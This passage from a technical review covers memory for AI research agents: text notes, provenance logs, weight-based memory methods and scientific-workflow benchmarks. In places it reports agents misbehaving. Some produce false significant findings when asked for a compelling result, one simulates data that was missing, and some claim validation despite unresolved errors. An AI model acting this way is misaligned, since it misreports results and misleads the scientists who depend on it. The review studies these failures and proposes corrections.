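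Milosevic's system combines *episodic memory*, the last ten messages word for word, with *semantic memory*, a running summary of everything the agent has learned. When two values conflict, the newer one overwrites the older one. The comparison system uses embedding search. Each of six models answered 20 questions of each type:

| Type of question | Recent messages and summary | Search |
|---|---|---|
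| Current settings | 65–90% | 0–10% |
| Earlier facts | 25–40% | 60–85% |
| Contradictory parameters | 10–30% | 0–5% |

The summary worked best for current settings, and search worked best for earlier facts. Neither could handle contradictory parameters. The summary may have lost the old value, while search, as in the refund tasks, didn't mark which value was current.

In a separate test on 15 conversations, the summaries preserved only about 24% of the facts that the researcher checked. Using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the summaries made no difference, and forcing the facts into a fixed structure lowered the figure to 16%. The instruction to keep the most recent value may have caused some of the loss.

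The study also reports 70–85% accuracy in conversations of up to 15,000 messages, whereas GPT-4o with the full history failed at 10,000 because the history exceeded its context window. That comparison is now of limited use, since today's context windows could hold the entire conversation. Each length was tested with only 20 questions, so the accuracy figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Exact text matching may also have counted some correct answers as wrong because of their wording.

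A better memory would keep both values and record when each applied. *PACMI* (2026) proposes such a system, which tracks which memories depend on which others, so an outdated memory stops supporting new decisions but remains available as a historical record. In the enzyme project, such a system could keep the first two error figures and mark them as calculated before the temperature correction.

### Matching claims to evidence

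Agents that explore data also have to remember how strong the evidence for each idea is. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) built an agent that records this outside its context window. For each pattern it finds, the agent writes down a main explanation, alternatives, and planned checks for errors in the data. It then runs analyses and marks each explanation as supported, weakened, refuted or undecided.

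In one example, the agent finds that dyslexic readers lose more accuracy than other readers when they read faster. The effect is statistically significant, but repeating the analysis on random samples of the data gives inconclusive results. The agent records the finding as partly supported, so it remains cautious in its later claims.

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 40 real datasets, with up to 40 runs of code on each. They gave it no question to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each claim from 1 to 5 for how well the evidence supported it and for how much it added to a basic analysis. A claim counted as high-quality if it scored at least 4 on both:

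| Agent | Claims | High-quality claims | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 381 | 47 (12%) | 4.22 |
| SAGA, the best rival system | 250 | 52 (21%) | 3.80 |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 64 (25%) | 3.76 |
| StatefulDiscovery without external records | 184 | 24 (13%) | 3.11 |

The lead over SAGA is small enough to be chance. The drop from 64 high-quality claims to 24 without the external records is much better evidence that the records help. In that version, the agent still had its earlier conclusions in context, but it no longer had to save them and read them back in later rounds.

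The plain agent's claims were better supported on average, partly because it made safer claims. StatefulDiscovery produced more interesting claims, but they were somewhat less reliable. The external records reduced this loss of reliability but did not eliminate it.

These ratings can't detect the mistake in the notebook with twenty outcomes. The rating model received each claim with its evidence, but not the other analyses the agent had tried. If each of the agent's 40 code runs independently tested an effect that did not exist, the agent would have an 87% chance of finding at least one significant result. That result could then get full marks for support.

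### Recording why an agent made a decision

A provenance record shows where a result came from. The widely used W3C PROV standard describes data, the processes that produced them, and the people or programs responsible. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to include the prompts, responses and decisions of AI agents. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that the record should also explain why an AI-guided project took a particular path, linking each decision to the data and rule that led to it and to its consequences.

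For the six discarded runs, such a record might look like this:

```
decision:    exclude six runs
reason:      activity above 60 degrees looks impossible
assumes:     all temperatures are in Celsius
used by:     straight-line fit, smooth-curve fit
status:      valid
```

When the agent finds that ten files are in Fahrenheit, a program can look up every decision that assumes Celsius, change its status to "needs review", and then follow the links to the two fits. The agent doesn't have to remember the six runs or think to search for them. But this works only if someone wrote down the assumption when the agent made the decision, and assumptions that seem obvious are easy to leave out.

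Recording where each result came from is not enough to ensure that an agent uses it validly. In a further test on 24 task types, Pan and Chen included a memory that kept every record and its source, but it preserved none of the relations needed for the valid decisions, such as whether two measurements were comparable.

A reliable log could at least show whether an agent fixed its plan before it looked at the data. But a registered plan offers less protection for analyses by language models than for a new experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run the analysis many times with an available model and register only the version that works. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that nobody can use yet.

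Agents don't always search for significant results when told to. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, a 2026 comparison of Claude Code and Codex on social-science data, asked the agents to choose whichever defensible analysis best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, and both changes could be due to chance. Claude Code mainly became more generous in judging whether the estimates supported the hypothesis.

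A more open request had much worse results. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 88% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data.

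Gunsilius and colleagues propose correcting the p-value for how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, without relying on the agent's account of what it did. They run the code for the chosen analysis on many random subsets of the data to find those with a favourable p-value. Then they reset the agent, give it the subsets with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They divide its rate of choosing that analysis on favourable subsets by its overall rate, and multiply the original p-value by the result. If the agent chooses the analysis twice as often on favourable subsets as it does overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.06.

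In simulations, this brought the rate of false positives down to nearly 5%. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. The method requires many repeated runs, which would be expensive for a project with 300 tool calls. It also can't correct for a scientist who reads the agent's first result and then changes the prompt.

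## Experiments on memory held in weights or internal state

An agent that stores notes, logs or summaries as text has to find and reread them before it can use them. Researchers have also tried to build memory into the model itself. Some models have an internal state that changes as they read. Other methods continue to train the model, or a small addition to it, on new material. A further approach trains the model to choose what to carry forward in a short written memory. Nearly all the experiments used models far smaller than the leading models of December 2026.

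### An internal state of fixed size

With ordinary attention, a model keeps a key-value cache, which stores a set of numbers for every token the model has read. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports that this cache takes about 141 megabytes per thousand tokens for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At that rate, a million tokens would take more than 140 gigabytes.

A *recurrent* layer instead has a state of fixed size. It combines each new token with the old state to make a new state, then computes its output from the new state. State-space layers such as Mamba 2 work in much the same way. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets, but old and new information must share the same space. The simplest recurrent layers only add to the state, which eventually overflows. Mamba 2 lets old contents fade, and DeltaNet removes the old value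 for an item before it writes a new one.

Titans, a design from Google that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni introduced in *Titans* (2025), uses a small neural network, M, as the state. The model turns each token x into a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under that label. The memory's error is the squared distance between the value it gives for the key and the correct one:

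ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

At token t, the memory's weights change as follows:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

In words:

1. The model computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which shows how each weight in the memory affects the error. An unexpected token produces a large gradient, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise.
2. It multiplies the gradient by θ_t and subtracts it, which reduces the error. It also adds a share η_t of the previous change, so that the memory takes in more of what follows a surprise.
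3. It shrinks the old contents by a share α_t and adds the change.

The model sets α, η and θ separately for each token. If α were always 0.001, 37% of an item's original strength would remain after a thousand tokens, and almost nothing after ten thousand. For the memory to still hold the reason for discarding the six enzyme runs after a hundred thousand tokens, α would have to stay very close to zero throughout.

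### Training on the text as it arrives

*Test-time training* trains a language model on the text it is currently reading, using the usual training method. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model reads about a thousand tokens and predicts each one from those before it. It then adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual text more likely, and reads the next thousand. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain older information only in its weights. The updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the model, and each of these has a fixed partner layer to protect earlier knowledge.

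The model has to be trained for this beforehand. During the model's original training, Tandon and colleagues ran the same updates on each text and chose starting weights that gave good predictions after updating. In a small experiment, updating without this preparation was only slightly better than having no memory, but with it, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

### How much a fixed memory can hold

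Suppose a model has to repeat a million random tokens exactly, from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷). Each token takes 17 bits, so the whole text takes 17 million bits, or about 2.1 megabytes. If the model's internal state were smaller than that, at least two texts would produce the same state, and the model could repeat at most one of them correctly. A state of one million bits can hold only about 59,000 of the million tokens.

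Real text needs much less space because a language model can predict a lot of it. The 760-million-parameter models that Tandon and colleagues trained had an average prediction loss of about 2.8 on web text, which corresponds to 4 bits per token. With such a model, storing a million tokens would take about half a megabyte.

Exact numbers and identifiers are closer to the random case. After the words "the fitted temperature was", a model can predict that a number will follow, and perhaps its first digit, but not its last three digits. Each unpredictable digit takes 3.3 bits to store. A column of 100,000 measurements, each with five such digits, would need 1.7 million bits, about two fifths as much as a million tokens of ordinary text.

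Lack of space alone doesn't explain why existing designs forget. One of the test-time training models had 88 million weights that it could change as it read. At 16 bits each, these could in principle hold 80 times the information in a million random tokens. But the model has to store each item so that it can be retrieved separately, without knowing which items it will need. The model is also trained to predict the next words, and an old serial number seldom helps with that.

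### Exact recall

Behrouz and colleagues tested small models on finding a number hidden in a long text:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2 | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 47.2% | 5.4% |
| An earlier form of test-time training | 60.2% | 4.4% |
| Titans, memory alone | 100.0% | 80.2% |
| Titans, memory and limited attention | 99.6% | 97.4% |

Forgetting helped the memory. Without the α term, its score on a harder long-text test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

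Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt Titans because the original code was not public. Adding the memory gave better results than attention alone, but Titans still did slightly worse than an established system at recommending films. When they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn, accuracy barely changed over 50 rounds and then slowly declined. Their inputs were at most 512 tokens long, too short to test the results at 16,000 tokens.

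Tandon and colleagues ran a similar search for a hidden number at greater lengths. The first column of results is for a model that can attend to the last 8,000 tokens and has no other memory:

| Text length | Last 8,000 tokens only | With test-time training | With Gated DeltaNet | Full attention in one layer of six | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
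| 32,000 | 28% | 28% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 89% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 29% | 86% |

Neither test-time training nor Gated DeltaNet, a newer relative of DeltaNet, improved exact recall. The models found the number about as often as it fell within the last 8,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues didn't test Titans, but a similarly built method also scored 43% at 16,000 tokens. Titans' high recall may therefore depend on details of its design or training.

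Hybrids recover much of the lost recall. A hybrid with full attention in one layer out of six found nearly every number at 32,000 tokens, but most of this advantage disappeared at 128,000. Long random identifiers were harder to find: at 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model found 64% of them, the hybrid 6%, and the other models 3% to 5%.

Test-time training predicted ordinary text slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. Most of its advantage in prediction came from tokens early in the text. The prediction score is an average over all tokens, so it hardly changes if the model gets one old number wrong. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will remember its measurements.

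### Compact trained caches

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a small key-value cache for a particular set of documents and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model first generates a question and answer about a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens. It then processes the same conversation with the cache in place of the passage, and training adjusts the cache until the model's predictions match those it made with the passage in context. After training on many such conversations, the model can use the cache in place of the documents.

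On long-document benchmarks, models using these caches answered about as well as they did with the full text, while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Training a cache for an eight-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight high-end processors. Storing the same material in small additions to the weights harmed the model's other abilities more. As the additions grew, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while with larger caches it fell only to 54.3%.

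Hardalov and colleagues made a separate cache for each document and varied its size. The results show how much harder it is to compress numbers than prose:

| Information available | Questions about stories and articles | Calculations from financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Cache, 2 times smaller | 78.6% | 62.7% |
| Cache, 10 times smaller | 77.6% | 50.7% |
| Cache, 100 times smaller | 76.4% | 23.0% |
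| No document | 43.6% | 2.9% |

The comparison is imperfect because the questions about stories were multiple-choice and the model may have seen some of the texts in its original training. The financial reports were also shorter, so their smallest caches had room for only about ten tokens. But technical support documents of similar length lost almost nothing at the same compression, which suggests the tables of figures were the main problem. An agent could reasonably keep a cache of a laboratory's manuals, but it should read measurements from the original files.

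Caches can also interfere with each other. In one experiment, each of 20 fictional patients had a separately trained cache. The model answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right patient's cache loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which was worse than the 37.5% it scored with no records. Training the caches alongside each other raised the scores to 79.0% with only the right cache and 77.8% with all 20. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that separately trained caches worked together without further training, but had combined only two at a time.

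### Forgetting after repeated updates

Training a model on new material can sharply reduce its performance on what it learned before. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and *continual learning* is the attempt to avoid it. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists three common remedies: mixing old examples into the new training (replay), penalizing harmful changes to the weights (regularization), and training the new model to imitate the old one's answers (distillation).

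O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. Some questions asked for the fact itself, while others required the model to use it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. After the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the model on the first nineteen:

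| Training for each fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Imitating fixed answers from a copy that could see the fact | 13% |
| Writing its own answers, with corrections from such a copy | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others, and its recall of the first fact depended most on how the later ten were taught. It answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly when the ten came as varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they came as repeated statements, however it had learned the first fact. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference. Forcing each update to use a different part of the weights' input space made no clear difference.

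Even the best method lowered the model's average score on a small set of maths, general knowledge and formatting questions, from 81% to 62% after twenty facts. The invented facts mostly contradicted what the model had already learned, so adding ordinary laboratory results might do less harm.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested a method that keeps each weight within a narrow range, so that the distributed model file never changes. After three later updates, the model kept 31% of its recall of the first task. Each update also left less room for the next. At the measured rate, twelve updates would use 90% of total capacity.

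### Learning what to write down

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to manage a short memory in ordinary text. The notes stay readable, and the skill of choosing what to write is stored in the weights. In *MemAgent* (2025), Yu, Chen and colleagues have a model read a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens. After each piece, the model replaces its memory with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens. At the end, it answers the question from the memory alone. Training rewards a correct final answer and gives every memory update in that run the same credit.

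The 14-billion-parameter version of MemAgent answered 80% of questions correctly with documents of 7,000 tokens and 71% with documents of 3.5 million tokens, after rewriting its memory about 700 times. The accuracy of a model from the same family with an advertised million-token window fell from 60% to zero at 896,000 tokens. Without reinforcement learning, MemAgent did better than the ordinary models, but its accuracy still fell substantially as documents got longer.

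The memory can hold only about two kilobytes. That is enough because the model knows the question from the start and can discard everything unrelated to it, which an agent in the middle of a research project can't safely do.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to agents that search the web or shop online. At each turn, the agent writes one passage that combines its reasoning with what it needs to remember, then takes an action. Once the agent has written the next passage, the harness deletes the previous passage, action and result. They trained the agent on tasks with two questions and tested it on tasks with sixteen. On the sixteen-question tasks, the seven-billion-parameter agent performed 3.5 times as well as a model twice its size and used 3.7 times less memory. The larger model had no special training for these tasks, so memory management may account for only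 part of the gain.

### Finding and withdrawing a wrong result

If an agent has learned in its weights that the enzyme fails at 60 degrees and then discovers the Fahrenheit error, it can't find and delete that conclusion as it could in a file of notes. It can only ask itself questions, and the answers don't show where the information came from. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for facts the model had completely failed to recall, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later.

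A failure to answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact was still more likely under the model than before training. Typically, 69% of the original increase remained. O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover these facts, but they cite earlier work in which rephrased questions recovered supposedly deleted facts. A withdrawn result might therefore still influence an agent that no longer mentions it.

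The surest way to remove an update is to restore a copy of the weights saved before it. But to remove the fifth of twenty results, a laboratory would have to repeat the training for the fifteen that came after it. Training the model on a correction requires less training but risks more forgetting. Separate caches are easier to manage because the laboratory can delete the cache for a faulty document. However, it can't delete a single line from that cache, and Hardalov and colleagues warn that sensitive information in a cache may be difficult to audit or remove. MemAgent's written memory can be read and corrected at any point, but each rewrite destroys the previous version unless the harness saves it.

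### The case for learning

Tandon and colleagues argue that exact recall is the wrong goal for remembering a lifetime of experience. People forget the first word of a lecture but keep the understanding they gained. An agent's sense of which readings look odd may be as hard to put into notes as that understanding.

Some of the experiments support this argument. MemAgent had the same amount of room for notes with and without reinforcement learning, but only the version trained with it used the notes reliably in very long documents. Eyuboglu and colleagues took a model with a 128,000-token window and trained a cache for it on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers. The model translated much better with the cache than with as much of the book as fitted in its window. However, a hand-picked 60,000-token version of the book worked about as well as the cache, so selecting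 the right text was enough in this case.

Text is still the better way to store individual facts. After O'Neill and colleagues taught their model twenty facts with varied examples, it correctly answered about 46% of the questions that required using the earlier facts. When they also put the relevant fact in the prompt, it correctly answered 77%. An agent might therefore learn general skills through training but keep measurements, exclusions and conclusions in files it can correct.

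Some large models already use fixed-size states. Nvidia's Nemotron-H contains Mamba 2 layers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear builds on Gated DeltaNet. Both also use attention. These states change as the model reads, but the weights stay the same. Developers publish too little about their newest models for outsiders to know whether any leading commercial model changes its weights during use.

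## Benchmarks of scientific workflows

Several benchmarks from 2026 give agents whole research tasks, which require them to find, combine, remember and judge information as well as know the field. Agents do much better when more of the work is specified in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a set of well-defined physics calculations and 68% of research tasks with outputs that a program can check, but it passed only 23% of physics projects in which it also had to plan the research and write a paper. These benchmarks weren't designed to measure memory, so their scores alone can't show how many failures come from forgetting.

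### SciWorkBench

For *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) collected tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics from published papers and scientists' own projects. They checked 647 candidates for realism, completeness and reliable grading, and kept 98. The agent receives data files and a problem description, and has to choose a method without internet access.

Nine models were tested in Claude Code, Codex or both, for a total of 13 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the highest average score, 57.38 out of 100, followed by Opus 5 in Claude Code with 57.31 and Qwen3.8-Max with 49.43. GPT-5.6 Sol led in biology, Opus 5 in chemistry and materials science, and Qwen3.8-Max in physics.

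The 0.07-point gap at the top doesn't show which system is better, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex graded all the work, including its own. The grader wasn't told which model it was judging, but it could still favour work that resembled its own. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of physics projects, includes a comparison of graders that suggests this can happen. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44 of its own 166 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of them. On runs by GPT-6 Astra, the two graders passed almost the same number, 25 and 26.

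The models also ran at different reasoning settings, from medium for GPT-5.5 to maximum for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues repeated few of the runs because of their cost.

### The ruthenium-oxide task

One SciWorkBench task concerns ruthenium oxide, a catalyst for the half of water splitting that produces oxygen. Some forms of it wear out much faster than others in acid, and the agent has to choose the best of five explanations:

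- ruthenium dissolves
- the ruthenium atoms change their oxidation state
- water and protons affect the bulk of the catalyst
- the surface where the reaction takes place is unstable
- processes in the bulk and at the reaction surface act together

The data come from a published article and fill 117 files, plus a list of checksums for verifying them. The files include measurements of voltage, dissolved metal, X-ray spectra and water released on heating, as well as two atomic structures. The source tables contain 492,284 numbers. Even at two tokens per number, printing them all would nearly fill a million-token context window, so the agent needs to analyse them with code.

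An agent also has to get the units right. A hydrated form of the catalyst lasted 64.1 seconds and an anhydrous form lasted 549 hours, about 30,800 times as long. If the agent read both figures as hours, it would get a ratio of 8.6, and its program would still run without an error.

The reference answer is the last explanation, a combination of bulk and surface processes. Only about 0.05% of the ruthenium dissolved, which counts against the first explanation, and the X-ray spectrum shifted very little, which counts against the second. The agent must list evidence for and against each of the five explanations and connect its conclusion to the data through at least twelve steps of reasoning.

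The score gives limited information about whether the agent reached the right conclusion. Of the 100 points, 20 are for checking the data, 30 for reproducing particular numbers, 25 for comparing the explanations, 20 for the report and 5 for a file inventory and a figure. Choosing the right explanation earns only five of the 25 points for the comparison, so an agent could choose the wrong one and still score well, or choose the right one and lose most of its points elsewhere. It might also choose correctly because it remembers the conclusion from the published article.

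The rubric for this task doesn't isolate memory either, because it covers only the finished files. If the report leaves out the dissolution measurement, the agent may never have calculated it, may have lost it in a compaction, or may have decided it was irrelevant.

### How the agents went wrong

Zhang and colleagues identified three recurring problems in the failed runs. They illustrated each with selected examples but did not count how often it occurred.

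Agents often knew the relevant science but followed the wrong procedure. A magnet's response depends on whether the applied field is rising or falling, an effect called hysteresis, so an analysis has to separate the two parts of the measurement in the order they were recorded. Some agents recognised hysteresis but didn't separate the two parts. In a protein study, an agent found that the raw measurements were missing, then simulated results from lists of sequences and annotations. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, because the agent had noticed the problem before it went ahead.

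Agents also struggled to combine images with other evidence. To measure particles in a microscope image, an agent has to recognise them, outline them and use the scale bar to convert pixels into lengths. Some agents estimated the sizes by eye. Others relied on brightness alone and counted parts of the background as particles, which would distort every later statistic.

The third problem was self-correction. Agents checked that their code ran and that the required files existed, but often didn't check whether the result made scientific sense. To work out a crystal's structure from X-ray data, an agent first has to choose the crystal's symmetry. A chemically implausible structure suggests that this choice may be wrong, but agents often kept refining the structure. In a quantum simulation, an agent varied the numerical settings to see whether the result was stable. The result hardly changed,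 and the agent took this as confirmation, but the settings might not have been affecting the calculation at all.

The crystal example is the closest to the Fahrenheit error in the enzyme project. An agent that fails to revisit an earlier choice may have lost track of it, or may have retained it but found no reason to question it.

### Changing the harness

Four of the models worked in both harnesses:

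| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

On average the differences cancel out almost exactly, so neither harness is better in general. But the choice of harness can greatly change the gap between two models. Kimi K3 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by 3 points in Codex and by 25 in Claude Code.

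The two largest differences are probably not due to chance. If the difference between a model's scores in the two harnesses has a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference over 98 tasks is 35/√98, or about 3.5 points. The two largest differences, 14 and 15 points, are about four times that, while the two smaller ones are less than twice that. GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 also did better in Claude Code in every field, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in Codex in every field.

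Such differences could come from how each harness compacts a long history, but the two harnesses also have different standing instructions and tools, and a model may have trained with tools more like those of one than the other. Zhang and colleagues compared only complete harnesses, so their results don't separate these causes. To measure the contribution of memory, someone would have to keep one harness and change only its compaction or notes, as in the experiments on LOCA-bench.

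### Terminal-Bench-Science and newer models

SciWorkBench didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which both appeared in September 2026. Their results on other benchmarks suggest that the best SciWorkBench scores are already out of date.

Terminal-Bench, a team that tests agents at the command line, released Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026. The team selected 70 tasks from 920 proposals by researchers. In one, the agent must use satellite data to work out how each of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained. In another, it must prove a mathematical inequality in a form that a computer can check. Test programs examine the files the agent produces. Each model tries each task three times, for a total of 210 runs per model.

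At the launch, Opus 5 solved 30.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, the leaderboard of one of the project's sponsors, GPT-6 Astra later reached 68.1% and Opus 5.5 63.3%. The table compares these models on four benchmarks. The SciWorkBench figures are average scores, and the others are percentages of runs or tasks passed:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
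|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorkBench | 57.4 | not tested | 57.3 | not tested |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 68.1% | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| FrontierPhysics | 7.1% | 23.2% | 9.5% | 27.4% |
| GeneBench-Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | – | – |

The improvement on Terminal-Bench-Science may be somewhat exaggerated. Reviewers rejected tasks that leading systems already solved easily, and they calibrated the difficulty against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This lowers those two models' scores, so a new model with different weaknesses could do better even if it were no more capable overall. But GPT-6 Astra also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on FrontierPhysics. On GeneBench-Pro, which tests multi-stage statistical analysis in genomics and medicine, OpenAI itself measured a gain of only 5 points.

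Scores for the same model can differ considerably between sources. Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that Anthropic scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists it at 40.0%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance and could come from a difference in harness or settings. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra, 64.6%, was close to the leaderboard's.

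GPT-6 Astra solved 80% of the mathematical tasks but only about 60% of those in the life and physical sciences. This may be because it is clearer what counts as a correct result in mathematics, but it could also be because the sets of tasks differ in difficulty.

Many of the runs may have fit in the context window without compaction, despite their high token counts. GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 billion tokens in its 210 runs, or 11 million per run. These tokens cost about $2.17 per million, far below the $10 that OpenAI charges for fresh input, so most of them must have been cached history that the harness sent again. If each tool call added 4,000 new tokens, as in the enzyme project, a run of 74 calls would use 11 million tokens but end with a history of only about 300,000. By the same estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's runs would have averaged 141 calls and ended at about 560,000 tokens. Some runs were surely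 much longer than average.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an even newer model, which solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Such a result shows what an agent can achieve at its best, but a benchmark better indicates how often it succeeds because it also counts the failures.

### Other tests of research

Zhang and colleagues mention two more benchmarks from 2026. AstaBench tests how agents use tools in a predefined scientific environment, and ASI-Bench tests whole projects. Giving every agent the same tools makes models easier to compare but removes some decisions a scientist would have to make. A score for a whole project includes those decisions, but it combines the effects of memory with those of every other ability the project needs.

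CORE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025) are now mainly of historical interest. CORE-Bench tested whether agents could reproduce the computational results of published papers, and PaperBench did the same for machine-learning research. You et al. point out that giving an agent the original paper already fixes much of the question and the structure of the solution. The agent still has a lot to keep track of, but it makes fewer early choices that a later discovery could overturn.

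### Well-defined calculations

Agents do far better when someone else has turned the research question into a calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI.

One task is based on a published paper that derives equations for black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. The agent has to find the paper, adapt the equations to four dimensions, solve them numerically and report a single number. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do the task.

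| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once per condition, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance. With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which no model solved. The agent had to work backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it. The researchers had at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

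These results make it unlikely that a lack of knowledge or mathematical skill explains most of GPT-6 Astra's failures in larger projects. The model also knew much of the literature well enough to solve 46 problems without looking anything up. But the problems were well defined and the runs were short. With web search, GPT-6 Astra used about 750,000 tokens per problem, a fifteenth of what it used per run on Terminal-Bench-Science. Comparing these results with larger projects therefore can't show whether agents struggle with the length of the work or with its open questions.

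Some of the errors resemble those in the controlled experiments. For one problem, Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of those in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web search, so it had probably confused two similar pieces of text. GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the later ones. This error spread because the agent remembered a wrong result and kept using it.

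Chandra and colleagues note that a calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, a question and a way to make the question precise. If the problem is too hard, a good researcher may switch to a simpler one that is just as interesting. In their experience agents do this badly, but they had no way to measure it.

### Physics projects from start to finish

FrontierPhysics includes much more of this earlier work. Its 56 tasks come from 42 physicists, who based them on their own projects, which took about 270 days on average. The agent gets a short brief, like one from a supervisor to a student, and up to ten hours to search the literature, plan the research, carry it out and write a paper. To pass, the agent must produce numbers that satisfy a test program and a paper that meets every essential requirement set by the physicist.

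Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% of its runs but passed in only 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra got them right in 39.3% and passed in 23.2%. For both models, about two fifths of the papers with the right numbers failed an essential requirement.

Physicists then read the records of 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. The test had originally failed 143 of these runs, nine of them wrongly. A run could have several faults:

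| Fault | Share of the 143 runs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that was not rigorous enough | 48% |
| Lack of an expert's intuition or experience | 34% |
| Problems with finding or using the literature | 27% |
| Instructions missed or misunderstood | 26% |

A typical lapse in rigour was a check that relied on the assumption it was supposed to test. In the enzyme project, an agent might fit a curve to half of the files and confirm it with the other half, even though both halves contained temperatures in Fahrenheit. The two curves would agree, and the agent would become more confident in a wrong result without having forgotten anything.

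The category most closely related to memory is incoherent reasoning, which includes agents that realise they are wrong and later forget it. The physicists gave this label to nine of the 143 runs (6%). In three, the agent knew that the last third of its results was noisy but published them without correcting for the noise. In three others, it kept an incorrect sign rule, described the unresolved problem in an appendix and still claimed to have validated the model. The information was in the agent's own paper, so a larger memory would not have been enough.

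Memory may account for more or less than 6% of the failures, because the label also covers ordinary contradictions, which need not involve forgetting, and other labels may include memory problems. For example, an agent that missed an instruction may have lost it in a compaction. When an agent was aware of an instruction but failed to apply it, the physicists sometimes attributed this to a lack of intuition. They had no separate category for information that had dropped out of the context.

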